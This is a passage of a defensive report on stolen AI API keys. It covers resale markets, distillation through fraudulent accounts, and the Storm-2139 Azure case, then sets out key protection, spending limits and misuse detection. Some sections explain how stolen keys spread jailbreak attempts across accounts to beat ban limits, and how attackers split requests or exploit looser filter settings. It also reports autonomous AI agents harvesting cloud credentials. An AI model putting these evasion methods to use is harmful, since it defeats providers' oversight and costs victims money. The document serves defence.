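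| October 2026 | about 800,000 | 30 hours | 7 a second | Read and McCarthy |

The rates don't translate directly into costs, since a call can return anything from one word to a long report. They also come from investigations of notable cases, so they show what a thief can do with a key but are weak evidence about the average theft.

AI agents have also sped up the theft. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a group that broke into one organisation's cloud and set up a team of agents there. The agents collected thousands of credentials in under six hours and handled errors without human help. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports that an autonomous agent tried to get AWS credentials from the AI search company Perplexity, which blocked it, and that related attacks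 obtained cloud credentials from two other companies.

### Who buys the access

Unit 42 found that many buyers of stolen access are developers who want to use the best models more cheaply. Some may not know the access is stolen, since the seller can look like any other discount service. Most of the known reasons for buying are unrelated to prohibited content.

Some people buy stolen access because the provider won't sell to them. AI companies restrict some services by region, which helps drive the trade that Unit 42 describes. Amazon restricted its services in Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, and Sysdig found a Russian student using stolen AWS credentials for a university project, a chatbot that would show students their timetables and grades. Sysdig says people whom a provider has banned are also a market for stolen access.

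Buyers who want to copy a model need far more access than a student does. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on a stronger model's answers. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch, but it takes a great many answers. Buying them through a reseller lowers the cost and hides who is collecting them. OpenCode and another platform, CommandCode, attributed their October break-ins to distillation attempts, though many of the October investigations were still unfinished when Wiz reviewed them.

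Attackers also use stolen keys themselves. In November 2026, Amazon described criminals who had taken over an open-source tool for testing companies' defences and were using it to steal keys to AI models. *Pirater pour survivre* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that the criminals then used the stolen keys to run their own AI agents. An agent that runs on a stolen key costs its operator almost nothing and can search for more keys. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, argues that protecting keys therefore also protects other organisations, which would otherwise face large numbers of cheap automated attacks.

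It is unknown how much of the stolen access serves harmful purposes. The most detailed figures come from Sysdig, which found in 2024 that about 95% of the prompts it captured involved role-play, most of it sexual. Such prompts may break a provider's rules, but they are much less serious than requests for help with a weapon or a cyberattack. However, the sample is old, and it came from attackers who hadn't checked whether the victim was keeping logs. Some others did check, and avoided credentials for accounts that logged prompts. People with something serious to hide are probably more likely to check.

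Victims often can't tell what a stolen key was used for, because the attacker may have turned off logging or the victim may never have kept logs. The bill shows how many text tokens the thief used and on which model, but not what the thief asked. A reseller also mixes many customers' requests under one key, so a single harmful prompt doesn't show what the other requests were for.

Even if only a small share of resold calls are harmful, the total could be large. Resellers can generate tens of millions of calls a day, according to Unit 42. If one call in a thousand were a request for prohibited help, ten million calls would include 10,000 such requests. The provider's records would list each one under the owner of a stolen key or an account with a false name.

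## What a stolen key lets an attacker get past

A stolen key doesn't switch off the content filters. If a thief uses the shop's key to ask for help with a nerve agent, the provider's classifiers check the request just as they would if the shop had sent it, and the model is just as likely to refuse. Even so, a stolen key threatens the guardrails, as rewording does, and not just the shop's budget.

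That is mostly true of the checks that judge one request at a time. But a provider also has safeguards that depend on knowing who sent the request. It warns, restricts and bans accounts, and sets how strict some other checks are for each account. When a request arrives with a stolen key, these safeguards act on the shop instead of the thief.

The thief's requests don't go through the shop's website, so they avoid everything the shop built itself, such as its login and any filter. The thief can also write whatever system instructions they like.

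### Blame, bans and repeated attempts

Someone who tries jailbreaks from their own account risks losing it, and the provider may have their name and payment details. If they use a stolen key, the provider's records point to the shop that owns it, and the shop gets the warning email. If nobody there responds, the provider suspends the shop's account. The thief loses one key, and a reseller with a pool of keys switches to another.

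The provider may also be slower to act. It can readily close a new account that sends only harmful requests, but cutting off an established business could break its product. An attacker who steals a key to an old account with a clean record therefore probably has more time than one who opens a new account.

Bans work mainly by limiting the number of attempts per account. Suppose the provider closes an account after 50 jailbreak attempts, and each attempt has a 0.3% chance of success, as in the shop's test. The formula for repeated attempts then gives an attacker with one account a 14% chance of at least one success. Five stolen keys raise the chance to 53%, and 20 raise it to 95%, even if the provider enforces the limit on every account.

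A stolen key also makes the attempts free, but a thousand short questions cost little even at full price, so few people would steal a key just to save money on jailbreaks. The saving is much larger for long jobs, such as running an AI agent for days to look for flaws in other companies' software.

Misuse is also harder to notice when the stolen key belongs to a busy customer. Suppose a company sends a million requests a day and the classifiers wrongly flag 0.1% of them, or about 1,000. A thief who adds 50 flagged requests raises the count to 1,050, which could pass for normal variation. On a new account, those 50 would be most of the traffic. High volume is less help to the thief when the subject is grave, because one clear request about nerve agents from a shoe shop's account should stand out however many other requests the shop sends.

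A thief with several keys can also split a request into parts and send each part with a different key. Each part then seems to come from a different company, so the provider has no obvious reason to read them together.

Finally, the thief gets the account's permissions and filter settings. A key from a company with looser settings may be worth much more than one that reaches only a single small model with strict filters. These settings can vary widely between customers, as they do on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

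### Azure's safeguards and the Storm-2139 case

In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139. It accuses the group of using stolen keys to make prohibited images through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. The service's models included DALL·E, which makes images from written descriptions. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) describes the alleged scheme and the safeguards around the service.

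The first safeguard is limited access. Customers must meet Microsoft's eligibility criteria, give accurate names and contact details, and accept rules on what they may generate. After that, they need only an API key to use the service, so anyone with a stolen key skips the vetting.

Next, the content filters use several classifiers to check both the prompt and the result for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rate each on a four-level scale from safe to high. Microsoft trained and tested the text filters in eight languages, but the service works in many more, so rewording a prompt in one of the others could help an attacker. By default, Azure also rewrites every DALL·E prompt to make it safer, for example where the image would show a public figure.

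Customers can change some of this filtering. A separate classifier for jailbreaks is optional. Azure normally holds back streamed text until the filters have checked it, but a customer who wants faster answers can have the text delivered immediately, and any warning then arrives late. A thief who uses that customer's key also gets the text before the filters have checked it.

Behind the filters is Microsoft's abuse monitoring, for which it stores prompts and results for up to 30 days.

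Two exceptions matter most for key theft:

- Trusted customers can apply for full control of the content filters.
- Customers who handle confidential or legally regulated data can apply to switch off abuse monitoring, and Microsoft then stores none of their prompts or results.

Microsoft grants the second exception where it considers harmful output or misuse unlikely. That judgment may be sound for a hospital or a law firm, but it doesn't apply to someone who steals the customer's key. If the customer had both exceptions, the thief could face weak filters and leave no stored text for anyone to review. Microsoft doesn't allege that any of the victims in this case had either exception, so the exceptions don't explain how the group got its images.

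According to the complaint, Microsoft noticed in late July 2024 that someone was using customers' keys to generate prohibited content, and its investigation found that the keys were stolen. They belonged to several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft alleges that the defendants' software sent users' requests under the victims' keys and helped users work out from rejected requests how to get around the filters. Microsoft also alleges that the defendants made thousands of harmful images, and it seeks damages for at least 2,500 acts of circumvention.

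Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides the group into creators, providers and users. Creators wrote the tools. Providers adapted them and supplied them to users, often with several levels of service and payment. Users made the images, many of them sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. The complaint names four people as creators or providers and says they appear to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

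It also lists seven unnamed users, only four of whom allegedly made harmful images. The other three apparently used the stolen access without breaking the content rules. Some customers seem to have wanted only free use of the model, even though Microsoft says the service's makers designed it for abuse.

The case supports part of the objection about filters. The filters evidently still ran on requests made with stolen keys, since users could learn from the rejections. But a rejection had no consequences for the users, and the account at risk belonged to someone else. Microsoft's description of the case implies that the filters reduced what the group could make, but that the misuse stopped because Microsoft cancelled and replaced the victims' credentials. Microsoft says it would otherwise have continued beyond September 2024.

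The stolen keys led back to the victims, so investigators needed other evidence to trace the group. Microsoft (2025) reports in its annual *Digital Defense Report* that they used public information and content provenance tools, which read the origin labels that Azure attaches to images. After Microsoft seized one of the group's websites, suspected members began to blame one another, and some emailed tips to Microsoft's lawyers. The sender of one email claimed that a single intermediary service had more than 3,500 users, a figure that Microsoft published without confirming.

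### What a court has decided

Nearly all of this is still only alleged. The case is before Judge Michael Nachmanoff in a federal court in Virginia, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize the website. A judge can grant such orders when the plaintiff seems likely to win, without deciding whether the accusations are true.

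Microsoft has also given two accounts of how the keys were stolen. In *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, which announced the lawsuit in January 2025, Microsoft lawyer Steven Masada wrote that the group used credentials scraped from public websites. Microsoft was more cautious in its complaint the following month, saying that the precise way the group obtained all the keys was unknown. Some may well have come from public code and others from break-ins.

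In March 2025, Microsoft referred the case to the US Justice Department, the FBI, Britain's National Crime Agency and Europol. *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, Microsoft's list of its actions up to June 2026, reports the seizure but no judgment or arrests. The list mentions arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt in two other cases, so Microsoft would probably have mentioned similar results here.

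### Fraudulent accounts that replace one another

An attacker can also get around bans without a stolen key. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the developers went through resellers and used Claude's answers to train their own models.

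One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once across Anthropic's own API and other companies' clouds. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place. The reseller also mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers, which made the pattern harder to see.

Across all three campaigns, accounts averaged under 700 exchanges each, which an ordinary programmer could easily reach. But Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges came through hundreds of accounts, so those accounts must have averaged thousands each.

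The example prompt Anthropic gives asks for careful data analysis, which would be an unremarkable request from any one customer. It became suspicious only because variations arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. A system that scored each account separately could have cleared every account.

These campaigns aimed to copy Claude's abilities, and most of the requests may have been harmless in themselves. Still, someone who wanted prohibited answers could use the same kind of network to spread out jailbreak attempts. It would differ from a pool of stolen keys in several ways:

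| | The attacker's own account | A fraudulent account | A stolen key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The attacker | Whoever runs the network | The victim |
| Where the records point | The attacker | An invented customer | The victim |
| What a ban costs the attacker | The account, and perhaps their anonymity | Another sign-up | One key from the pool |
| Account history | The attacker's | Little or none | The victim's |
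| Permissions and filter settings | The attacker's | Usually those of a new customer | The victim's |
| Who might notice | The provider | The provider | The provider and the victim |

In the last row, fraudulent accounts have the advantage over stolen keys. A company whose key is stolen will at least get an unusual bill, but nobody outside the provider has a reason to look at an invented customer's account.

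Stolen keys are harder to link to one another than accounts an attacker opens. Anthropic linked DeepSeek's accounts partly because they shared payment methods and synchronized their requests. Keys stolen from 20 companies come with each company's own payment record and history, so the provider has to rely on the requests themselves, their timing or the network addresses they come from.

Anthropic competes with the developers it accuses, though it says it attributed each campaign with high confidence. It matched technical records to the developers' infrastructure and, in some cases, to individual staff. It also caught MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

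### Credentials that come with fewer refusals

Programmes such as Daybreak Blue, which relax guardrails for vetted security teams, are a sensible way to reduce over-refusal. They also make those teams' credentials more attractive to thieves.

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra completed almost no exploit-writing tasks without such approval and nearly all of them with it. A thief with an ordinary key would still have to find a jailbreak for most of these tasks, but a thief with an approved team's key could simply ask.

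Abuse is also harder to detect on these accounts. A request for an exploit is unusual from a shoe shop but routine from a company that tests other companies' defences. If a thief's requests resemble the company's normal work, the provider may have little in the text to tell them apart.

Approval under the programmes leaves some restrictions in place. OpenAI also ties approval to a particular project and model, so a key stolen from a different project at the same company shouldn't give an attacker the approved access.

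OpenAI requires a list of permitted network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber. This is the most useful protection against a copied key, because the key won't work from any other address. It won't stop an intruder who has taken over one of the customer's machines and can send requests from a permitted address.

Even careful vetting only establishes who a customer was when they applied. Suppose a programme has 1,000 member organisations and each has a 1% chance of having a key stolen in a given year. The provider should then expect about ten stolen keys a year, even if it never approved a dishonest applicant. The provider therefore needs to limit what each key can do as well as who gets one.

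Dishonest applicants are also a risk. Anthropic found that people who set up fraudulent accounts most often exploited its routes for education, security research and start-ups, and it has since tightened verification for all three. It doesn't report how many of those accounts got looser guardrails rather than ordinary access.

The programmes are still worth running despite these risks. Without them, security teams would get the same refusals as everyone else and lose help every day, while the extra danger arises only when someone steals a key. But a company that joins one should treat its approved key as much more sensitive than its other keys, and so should any supplier that holds it.

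### Whether downloadable models make both methods unnecessary

Anyone can download an open-weight model because its developer publishes the learned numbers that make it work. Whoever runs it needs no account, and no provider filters the answers or keeps records. They can also remove the model's trained refusals by changing its internals. If such a model is good enough for an attacker's purpose, neither a jailbreak nor a stolen key seems worth the trouble.

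Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones vary. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its general index of ability. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), it estimated a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

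The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 8–10 months on private tests but 4–6 months on public ones. Developers can't train on questions they have never seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide to new problems. If the scores Raschka used have the same weakness as other public tests, three months may be too short.

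For many harmful purposes, it makes no difference that open-weight models lag by several months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 report that GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes into working exploits before users had received the updates. A hosted model's guardrails can't prevent that kind of misuse, because the attacker doesn't need the hosted model.

The argument is weaker for abilities that only the newest closed models have, because guardrails and account checks can delay misuse until open models catch up. Epoch AI estimates that this takes about half a year in cybersecurity. During that time, a software company could use a closed model to find and fix flaws while attackers can't yet use it freely. A key stolen from an approved security team would remove that delay for whoever held it.

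The largest open models also need expensive hardware, so many people would have to rent it or pay a company to host the model. Either way, they would once more have an account with a provider that could check what they do. Thieves already target computers on which other organisations run open models, as Pillar's decoy servers showed, so downloadable models have created their own demand for stolen access.

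People have kept buying stolen access to closed models even as open ones improved. In October 2026, Wiz tracked a stolen key that was used heavily after a successful test on Claude Opus 5.5, which suggests that access to the best closed models is still worth stealing. It doesn't show that people with harmful aims need these models, because many buyers just want cheap help with programming. The Storm-2139 case is more relevant to harmful use. In 2024, some people who wanted prohibited images allegedly used stolen keys to get them from Microsoft, even though capable image generators had been free to download since 2022. Convenience may have mattered more to them than having no filters.

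Open and closed models aren't fully separate. Kimi, the leading open model in Raschka's comparison, comes from Moonshot, one of three developers that Anthropic accused of copying Claude through fraudulent accounts. Nobody has shown how much any such copying contributed to the current Kimi. If the accusation is right, though, fraudulent accounts on a closed service helped train open models, which are supposed to make such accounts unnecessary. Anthropic warns that models trained this way are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards.

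## Protecting keys and limiting the damage from a stolen one

Thieves still want access to closed models, so the shop with the customer-service assistant has to protect its key. It can do so in six steps:

1. List every key and who is responsible for it.
2. Delete the keys that nobody uses.
3. Replace long-lived keys with credentials that soon expire.
4. Restrict each credential to the models, project and network it needs.
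5. Set spending limits that stop service.
6. Scan code for secrets, and automatically cancel any that turn up.

The list comes first because the shop can't restrict or cancel a key it doesn't know about. But a company without a spending limit should set one before making the list, because it takes only a few minutes.

### Finding keys and deleting unused ones

For each key, the shop should record which program uses it, which suppliers have a copy and which employee is responsible for it. If an OpenAI key turns up in an old file, the shop can look up the user and organisation it belongs to. The lookup is listed in *Beveiliging en API-sleutelveiligheid*, OpenAI's Dutch index of help pages on key security.

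Keys need an owner partly because people leave their jobs. In *Should all users have hard spending caps?*, a customer on OpenAI's forum says a disgruntled former developer abused one of their company's keys and used 108 million text tokens. The customer noticed only because someone had funded the account twice in a day instead of about once a month.

Some types of key are safer than others when staff leave. According to Anthropic's *Authentication*, a personal key stops working when its owner loses access to the organisation. An older type, the workspace key, belongs to nobody and keeps working after its creator leaves. For shared programs, Anthropic recommends keys that belong to a service account, because a program running on an employee's key breaks when that employee leaves. But a departing developer may have copied a service account's key, so the shop should replace every key that person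 could read.

Deleting an unused key is free and permanently removes one thing to steal, but some program may still need it. Anthropic lets an administrator disable a key reversibly, so the shop can disable it first and delete it later if nothing breaks. The shop should wait long enough to cover jobs that run once a month.

The provider's list of keys doesn't include cloud credentials that could switch on an AI model, so the shop has to look for those in its cloud accounts.

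### Credentials that expire

The shop's server can avoid storing an AI key. Most cloud platforms can give a program a short-lived, signed statement of its identity. The program sends this statement to the AI provider, which checks the signature and compares the contents with a rule the shop wrote beforehand. If they match, the provider returns an access token that soon expires, and the program repeats the exchange when it needs another.

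This is called workload identity federation. Anthropic made it generally available in June 2026, as Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) announced, and OpenAI offers it too. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* gives the lifetime of a token. If the rule allows $L$ seconds and the identity statement has $R$ seconds left, the token lasts

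$$\max\big(60,\ \min(L,\ 2R)\big)$$

seconds. The shop can set $L$ anywhere from one minute to 24 hours, and the default is an hour. A statement with ten minutes left therefore yields a token that lasts at most 20 minutes.

Expiry makes old copies of a token useless, including those in backups and in files that malware collected days earlier. In the case Wiz tracked, the thief waited four days before using a stolen key heavily, and a one-hour token would have expired by then. Expiry is less useful against resellers who add a key to their pool within minutes. An intruder who controls the shop's server can also keep requesting new tokens.

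The main drawback is the setup. An administrator has to register the cloud platform with the provider, create a service account and write the rule. Anthropic's software development kits then renew the tokens automatically.

The switch to federation can fail without anyone noticing. If Anthropic's software finds an ordinary API key in the program's settings, it uses that key and ignores federation. The program still works, so the team believes it has migrated, but the old key can still be stolen. Anthropic therefore advises customers to check which credential the program is using, remove the old key everywhere, check again, and only then delete it from the account.

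A carelessly written rule can also let in the wrong program. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* recommends exact matches over broad patterns. Federation doesn't help much if the shop keeps a permanent cloud password that can obtain identity statements, because a thief can steal that password instead.

Programs that can't use federation can at least use keys with an expiry date. Anthropic's presets run from three hours to 30 days, and an organisation can set a maximum so that nobody creates a key that never expires. Keys that last less than a week expire without a warning email, so the shop needs its own reminder to avoid an outage.

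### Restricting each credential

A reseller wants a key that works from anywhere on the most expensive models, but the shop's assistant probably needs only one model and runs on a few servers.

OpenAI's *Admin APIs* describes how to give each project a list of permitted models or a list of blocked ones. A list of permitted models is safer, because a list of blocked ones leaves the project open to every model that OpenAI releases later, but someone must update the permitted list before the shop can try a new model. The restriction doesn't prevent misuse of permitted models.

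If the shop keeps the live assistant and its experiments in separate projects, a key leaked from one can't be used in the other. The shop can also limit what a key may do within its project, but new keys have full permissions by default, according to OpenAI's *Assign API Key Permissions*. The dialog for narrowing them doesn't appear for service account keys, which shared programs should use. With OpenAI's federation, an administrator can narrow the permissions in the rule instead.

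OpenAI requires a list of permitted network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber and offers it as an option for other API projects. This list is the most effective measure against resale. OpenAI's *IP allowlist* allows up to 50 addresses or ranges, and changes can take 15 minutes. The list suits servers with fixed addresses much better than developers who work from home or on trains.

Network lists fail in several ways:

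- If the shop lists a cloud company's whole address range, a thief can rent a server there.
- If the shop forgets its backup server, the provider will block the assistant just when the main server is down.
- A project's own list replaces the organisation's list instead of adding to it, so one loose project list can undo a strict general one.
- The list covers API requests but not logins to OpenAI's website, where an intruder could create keys or change settings.

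OpenAI also supports a stricter setup where the program presents a digital certificate along with its access token, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. But the shop then has to issue, protect and renew certificates, which is probably more work than a small business wants to take on.

### Alerts and limits

A spending alert sends a message while requests continue. A hard limit makes further requests fail. Providers use words such as "budget" for both, so the shop should read what happens at the threshold. The main providers' current offers differ:

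- OpenAI has both. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes monthly hard limits for an organisation or a project, and OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* adds one for a single key. Spending can slightly exceed the limit before it takes effect.
- Google can cap one service in one project each month, including its Gemini models, according to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*. New requests stop, requests already under way finish, and the customer pays for any overrun. Stephen and Babar (2026), in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, put the delay at about ten minutes for the caps in Google's AI Studio.
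- Anthropic lets customers limit monthly spending for each workspace, its name for a project. Anthropic's *Create and manage Workspaces in the Claude Console* excludes the default workspace, so the shop should run its assistant in another one.
- Amazon's ordinary budgets only send alerts. AWS re:Post's *Governing Amazon Bedrock Costs* explains how customers can build a hard stop, in which the alert starts a small program that denies access to the models. AWS is also introducing a limit that pauses a whole project, but so far only for some customers.

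A provider can change what a setting does after a customer has chosen it. Willison (2024), in *15th May 2024*, quoted OpenAI's promise to reject requests above a project's monthly budget. A later forum thread, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, quotes new wording that lets requests continue past the budget. The software company Torii reports that OpenAI brought hard limits back on 22 July 2026. A customer who set a budget in 2024 and never checked it again could have had only an alert for part of that time.

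Limits that the provider assigns are a poor substitute because they can be far higher than a customer's normal spending. The forum customer with the disgruntled developer spent about $200 a month, but OpenAI's limit for the account was $200,000. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* explains that accounts move to higher usage tiers automatically as they spend more. Google caps new paying accounts at $250 a month, but its highest tier allows $20,000 to more than $100,000.

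Charges can far exceed even a limit the customer chose. In a forum post, *~500$ in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, a Gemini user reports setting a limit of €600 and reaching €1,006.55 in May 2026. This is one customer's account, but it is a good reason to set the limit well below the most the shop could afford to lose.

### What a limit saves in a large theft

Suppose a theft costs $1 million, the highest figure in eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Can Cost Up to $1 Million* (2026), and takes eight hours. The thief is spending $125,000 an hour. If the shop has a hard limit of $5,000 and hasn't used any of it, the thief reaches it in 2.4 minutes.

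Delays make the loss larger. If $L$ is the amount left under the limit, $r$ the rate of spending and $d$ the delay before the limit takes effect, the thief can spend

$$L + r\,d$$

At the rate in the example, the delay soon matters more than the limit:

| Protection | What the thief spends |
|---|---|
| Hard limit of $5,000, no delay | $5,000 |
| The same limit with a ten-minute delay | about $25,800 |
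| The same limit with a one-hour delay | $130,000 |
| An alert that someone reads after six hours | at least $750,000 |
| Nothing, for eight hours | $1 million |

An hour's delay is realistic for a home-built spending limit. AWS re:Post's *How to Enforce Per-User Spending Limits on Amazon Bedrock* offers one version that works from billing data, with about that delay, and costs about $3.50 a month to run. Another version counts usage from request logs in near real time and costs about $15.50. The extra $12 is worth paying, provided an intruder can't switch off the logs.

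A spending limit does little to stop the thief from getting harmful answers. If a short request costs five cents, $5,000 pays for 100,000 of them. At the success rate in the shop's own test, $25 worth of jailbreak attempts, or 500 requests, would have about a 78% chance of producing at least one prohibited answer. The thief also keeps any answers received before the limit is reached.

The limit also applies to the shop's own use, so once the thief has used up the month's $5,000, shoppers get errors until someone raises the limit or the next month begins. An attacker could use a stolen key this way just to shut down the assistant. If each project has its own limit, someone who steals the test project's key can't use it to stop the live assistant.

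Staff should cancel the stolen key before they raise the limit, or the thief will spend the new allowance too. If someone lifts Google's cap, it won't trigger again that month unless they also increase the amount.

A rate limit, which restricts requests or text tokens per minute, slows the thief's spending. If the shop's rate limit caps spending at $50 an hour, the thief needs 100 hours to use up $5,000, which gives staff time to notice. But shoppers and the thief share the same limit, so the assistant may fail at busy times.

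### Scanning code and cancelling keys

Secret-scanning software searches code for text that looks like a credential. Many providers start all their keys with a fixed prefix, which makes the keys easy to recognise. The best time to scan is before the code leaves the developer's machine, because a key caught then doesn't have to be replaced. GitHub can block an upload that contains a recognised key. It also scans public code and reports matches to participating providers, which can cancel the keys.

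Cancellation has to be automatic because thieves tested decoy credentials within ten seconds. An automatic system may still be too slow to prevent the first test, but it can stop most of the spending that follows. If a person has to read an email and find the right page in the provider's console, the thief may have an hour or more to use the key.

Automatic cancellation can also take down a working service. A key that leaks from the shop's code may be the one the shop's assistant uses, and some matches will be false alarms. If a provider lets customers disable a key and re-enable it later, a program can disable a suspect key, and a person can decide later whether to delete it.

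Scanning finds only keys that appear in the code it searches, so it misses a key that malware copied from a laptop or that a supplier lost. It can also miss a key that a build tool inserts into a web page, where any visitor can read it. The shop should therefore scan the published site as well as its source code, and keep the key on its server.

### Who can change the settings

If the credential that sends requests can also change these restrictions, a thief can raise the spending limit, add expensive models, weaken the filters and turn off the logs. The assistant's credential should therefore only be able to send requests.

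OpenAI already separates some of these powers. In its standard roles, an ordinary project member can send requests, but only owners can change rate limits, and only the organisation's owners can change the network list. Members can still create their own keys, so the shop may want a custom role without that permission. Permissions from several roles add up, so a member's other roles can restore a permission that the custom role leaves out.

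Programs that manage the account need separate credentials as well. OpenAI's admin keys can't send requests to models, and OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform* says that only an organisation's owners can create them. A scanner that cancels keys automatically may need an admin key. Losing that key would be more dangerous than losing the keys it protects, so it belongs on a separate, well-guarded system.

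The training company KodeKloud explains that permission rules on Amazon's cloud can also require a particular guardrail on every request. Neither a careless developer nor a thief who can only send requests can then omit the guardrail.

Separation can cause delays in an emergency. If the assistant reaches its limit on a Saturday, someone with permission to raise it has to be available. A person who runs a business alone can use a separate administrator login for settings and never store its credentials on the server. This is weaker than having two people, but a thief who copies the server's key still can't change the limits.

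### Central gateways

A gateway is a server between a company's programs and the AI providers. Developers log in with their own credentials, and the gateway forwards their requests using the company's keys. Someone who steals a developer's laptop therefore doesn't get a provider key, and the company can cut off one person's access without replacing a key that everyone shares.

Gateways can also set finer limits than some providers do. Anthropic offers a gateway with daily, weekly and monthly caps for each developer. A daily cap of $170 would stop the thief in the example after about five seconds, and the developer would regain access the next day.

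The drawback is that the gateway holds every key, so a break-in there exposes a company's access to all its model providers at once, as NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* points out. Unit 42 recommends gateways, but its parent company sells one.

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used gateway software package, on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code searched each computer for cloud credentials, database passwords and the settings where programs often keep API keys. It then encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's.

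In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, trace the attack to a security scanner called Trivy. They explain that their build system didn't specify which version of the scanner to use, so it ran a compromised one. The scanner ran in an environment that held the long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM, so it could read them. The attackers didn't have to change LiteLLM's source code, because the credentials let them upload their own packages.

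LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes. NHS England Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* gives times that imply about three hours. LiteLLM tells anyone who installed the software between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC without specifying an exact version to check whether they were affected, and that longer period is the safer one to use. Some victims may not have known they had LiteLLM, because other packages can install it automatically.

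The incident is weaker evidence against gateways than it first appears. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official gateway image were unaffected because it used fixed versions of its components. The people at risk had installed the package from PyPI, whether or not they ran a central gateway. LiteLLM advised them to treat every credential on the affected machine as stolen and replace it.

LiteLLM has since begun moving to short-lived publishing credentials and separate environments for testing and release. It also plans to wait before adopting new versions of third-party packages, so that others have time to discover malicious ones. A company that runs a gateway should do the same and set spending limits with the provider, where an intruder in the gateway can't remove them.

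A gateway is probably worth the risk for a company with hundreds of developers, since the alternative is keeping keys on hundreds of laptops. The shop has one program on one server, so a gateway would mostly add another machine to protect.

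## Detecting misuse and responding to it

Limits on a key reduce the damage a thief can do, but someone still has to notice the theft and stop it. The evidence is split between the shop, which knows what requests it sent, and its provider, which knows what requests arrived under the shop's key.

### Records to keep

The shop's server should record every request the assistant sends, including the time, the model, the number of text tokens and the key's identifier (never the key itself). The shop should compare its own count with the provider's usage figures. A thief's requests never pass through the shop's server, so they appear only in the provider's figures.

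This comparison can catch thefts too small to show up as a jump in volume. The stolen keys that Wiz tracked in October received at most 120 calls a day for four days before the heavy use began. If the shop normally sends about 10,000 requests a day, 120 more would look like a slightly busier day. But if the server sent 10,000 and the provider counted 10,120, the shop should find out why. The two counts will rarely match exactly because of retries and failed requests, so the shop has to learn how much they normally differ.

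Some thieves try to look like the key's owner. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties and media. The hacktivist ran the month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, rotating among them so that the requests blended in with the owners' traffic. Comparing counts would still work here because it doesn't depend on what the requests look like. It is much harder at a company whose developers all call the provider from their own laptops, since nobody there has a complete record of the legitimate requests. Routing those calls through a gateway would provide that record.

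The shop also needs a log of changes to the account, such as new keys, new users and altered permissions. It should copy both logs to a separate account that the assistant's credential can't reach, because some thieves turn logging off. It is sensible to keep the logs for several months. One criminal in Anthropic's report used a stolen key for about three weeks, so a victim that kept its logs for only seven days couldn't have worked out when the misuse began.

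Deciding whether to keep the text of prompts and answers is harder. Some cloud platforms can log the text of every request on the account, including a thief's, and this may be the only way for the victim to learn what the thief asked. But the log would also contain whatever shoppers typed, so the shop should let fewer people read it and delete it sooner than its other logs.

### Warning signs

Each of these signs can have an innocent cause:

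| Sign | What a thief may be doing | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A sudden rise in volume | Reselling access or running AI agents | A sale, or a program stuck in a loop |
| Requests from a new country or network | Using the key from another server | A new server, or an employee travelling |
| A newly enabled model | Checking what the account can reach | A developer trying it out |
| New keys or service accounts | Keeping a way back in | A new project |
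| Disabled logging | Hiding the prompts | Someone saving on storage |
| More blocked requests | Trying jailbreaks, or selling to people who do | A stricter classifier, or one badly behaved shopper |

Disabled logging warrants an immediate call to whoever is on duty, because there is rarely a good reason to turn logging off and any later misuse becomes harder to see. A single request from a new address can probably wait until morning, unless a new key appears at about the same time.

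A shop whose API token is stolen may not be able to count the thief's blocked requests, because the error messages go to the thief. The shop depends on the model provider or cloud platform to report those requests.

Any request to a project that nobody uses is a warning. *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle* describes a customer's prototype that had been idle since November 2025. On 28 April 2026, someone used its key to run up about $6,000 in roughly 40 minutes, or $150 a minute on average. At that rate, the customer would have lost about $750 if an alarm had gone off at the first request and they had cancelled the key within five minutes.

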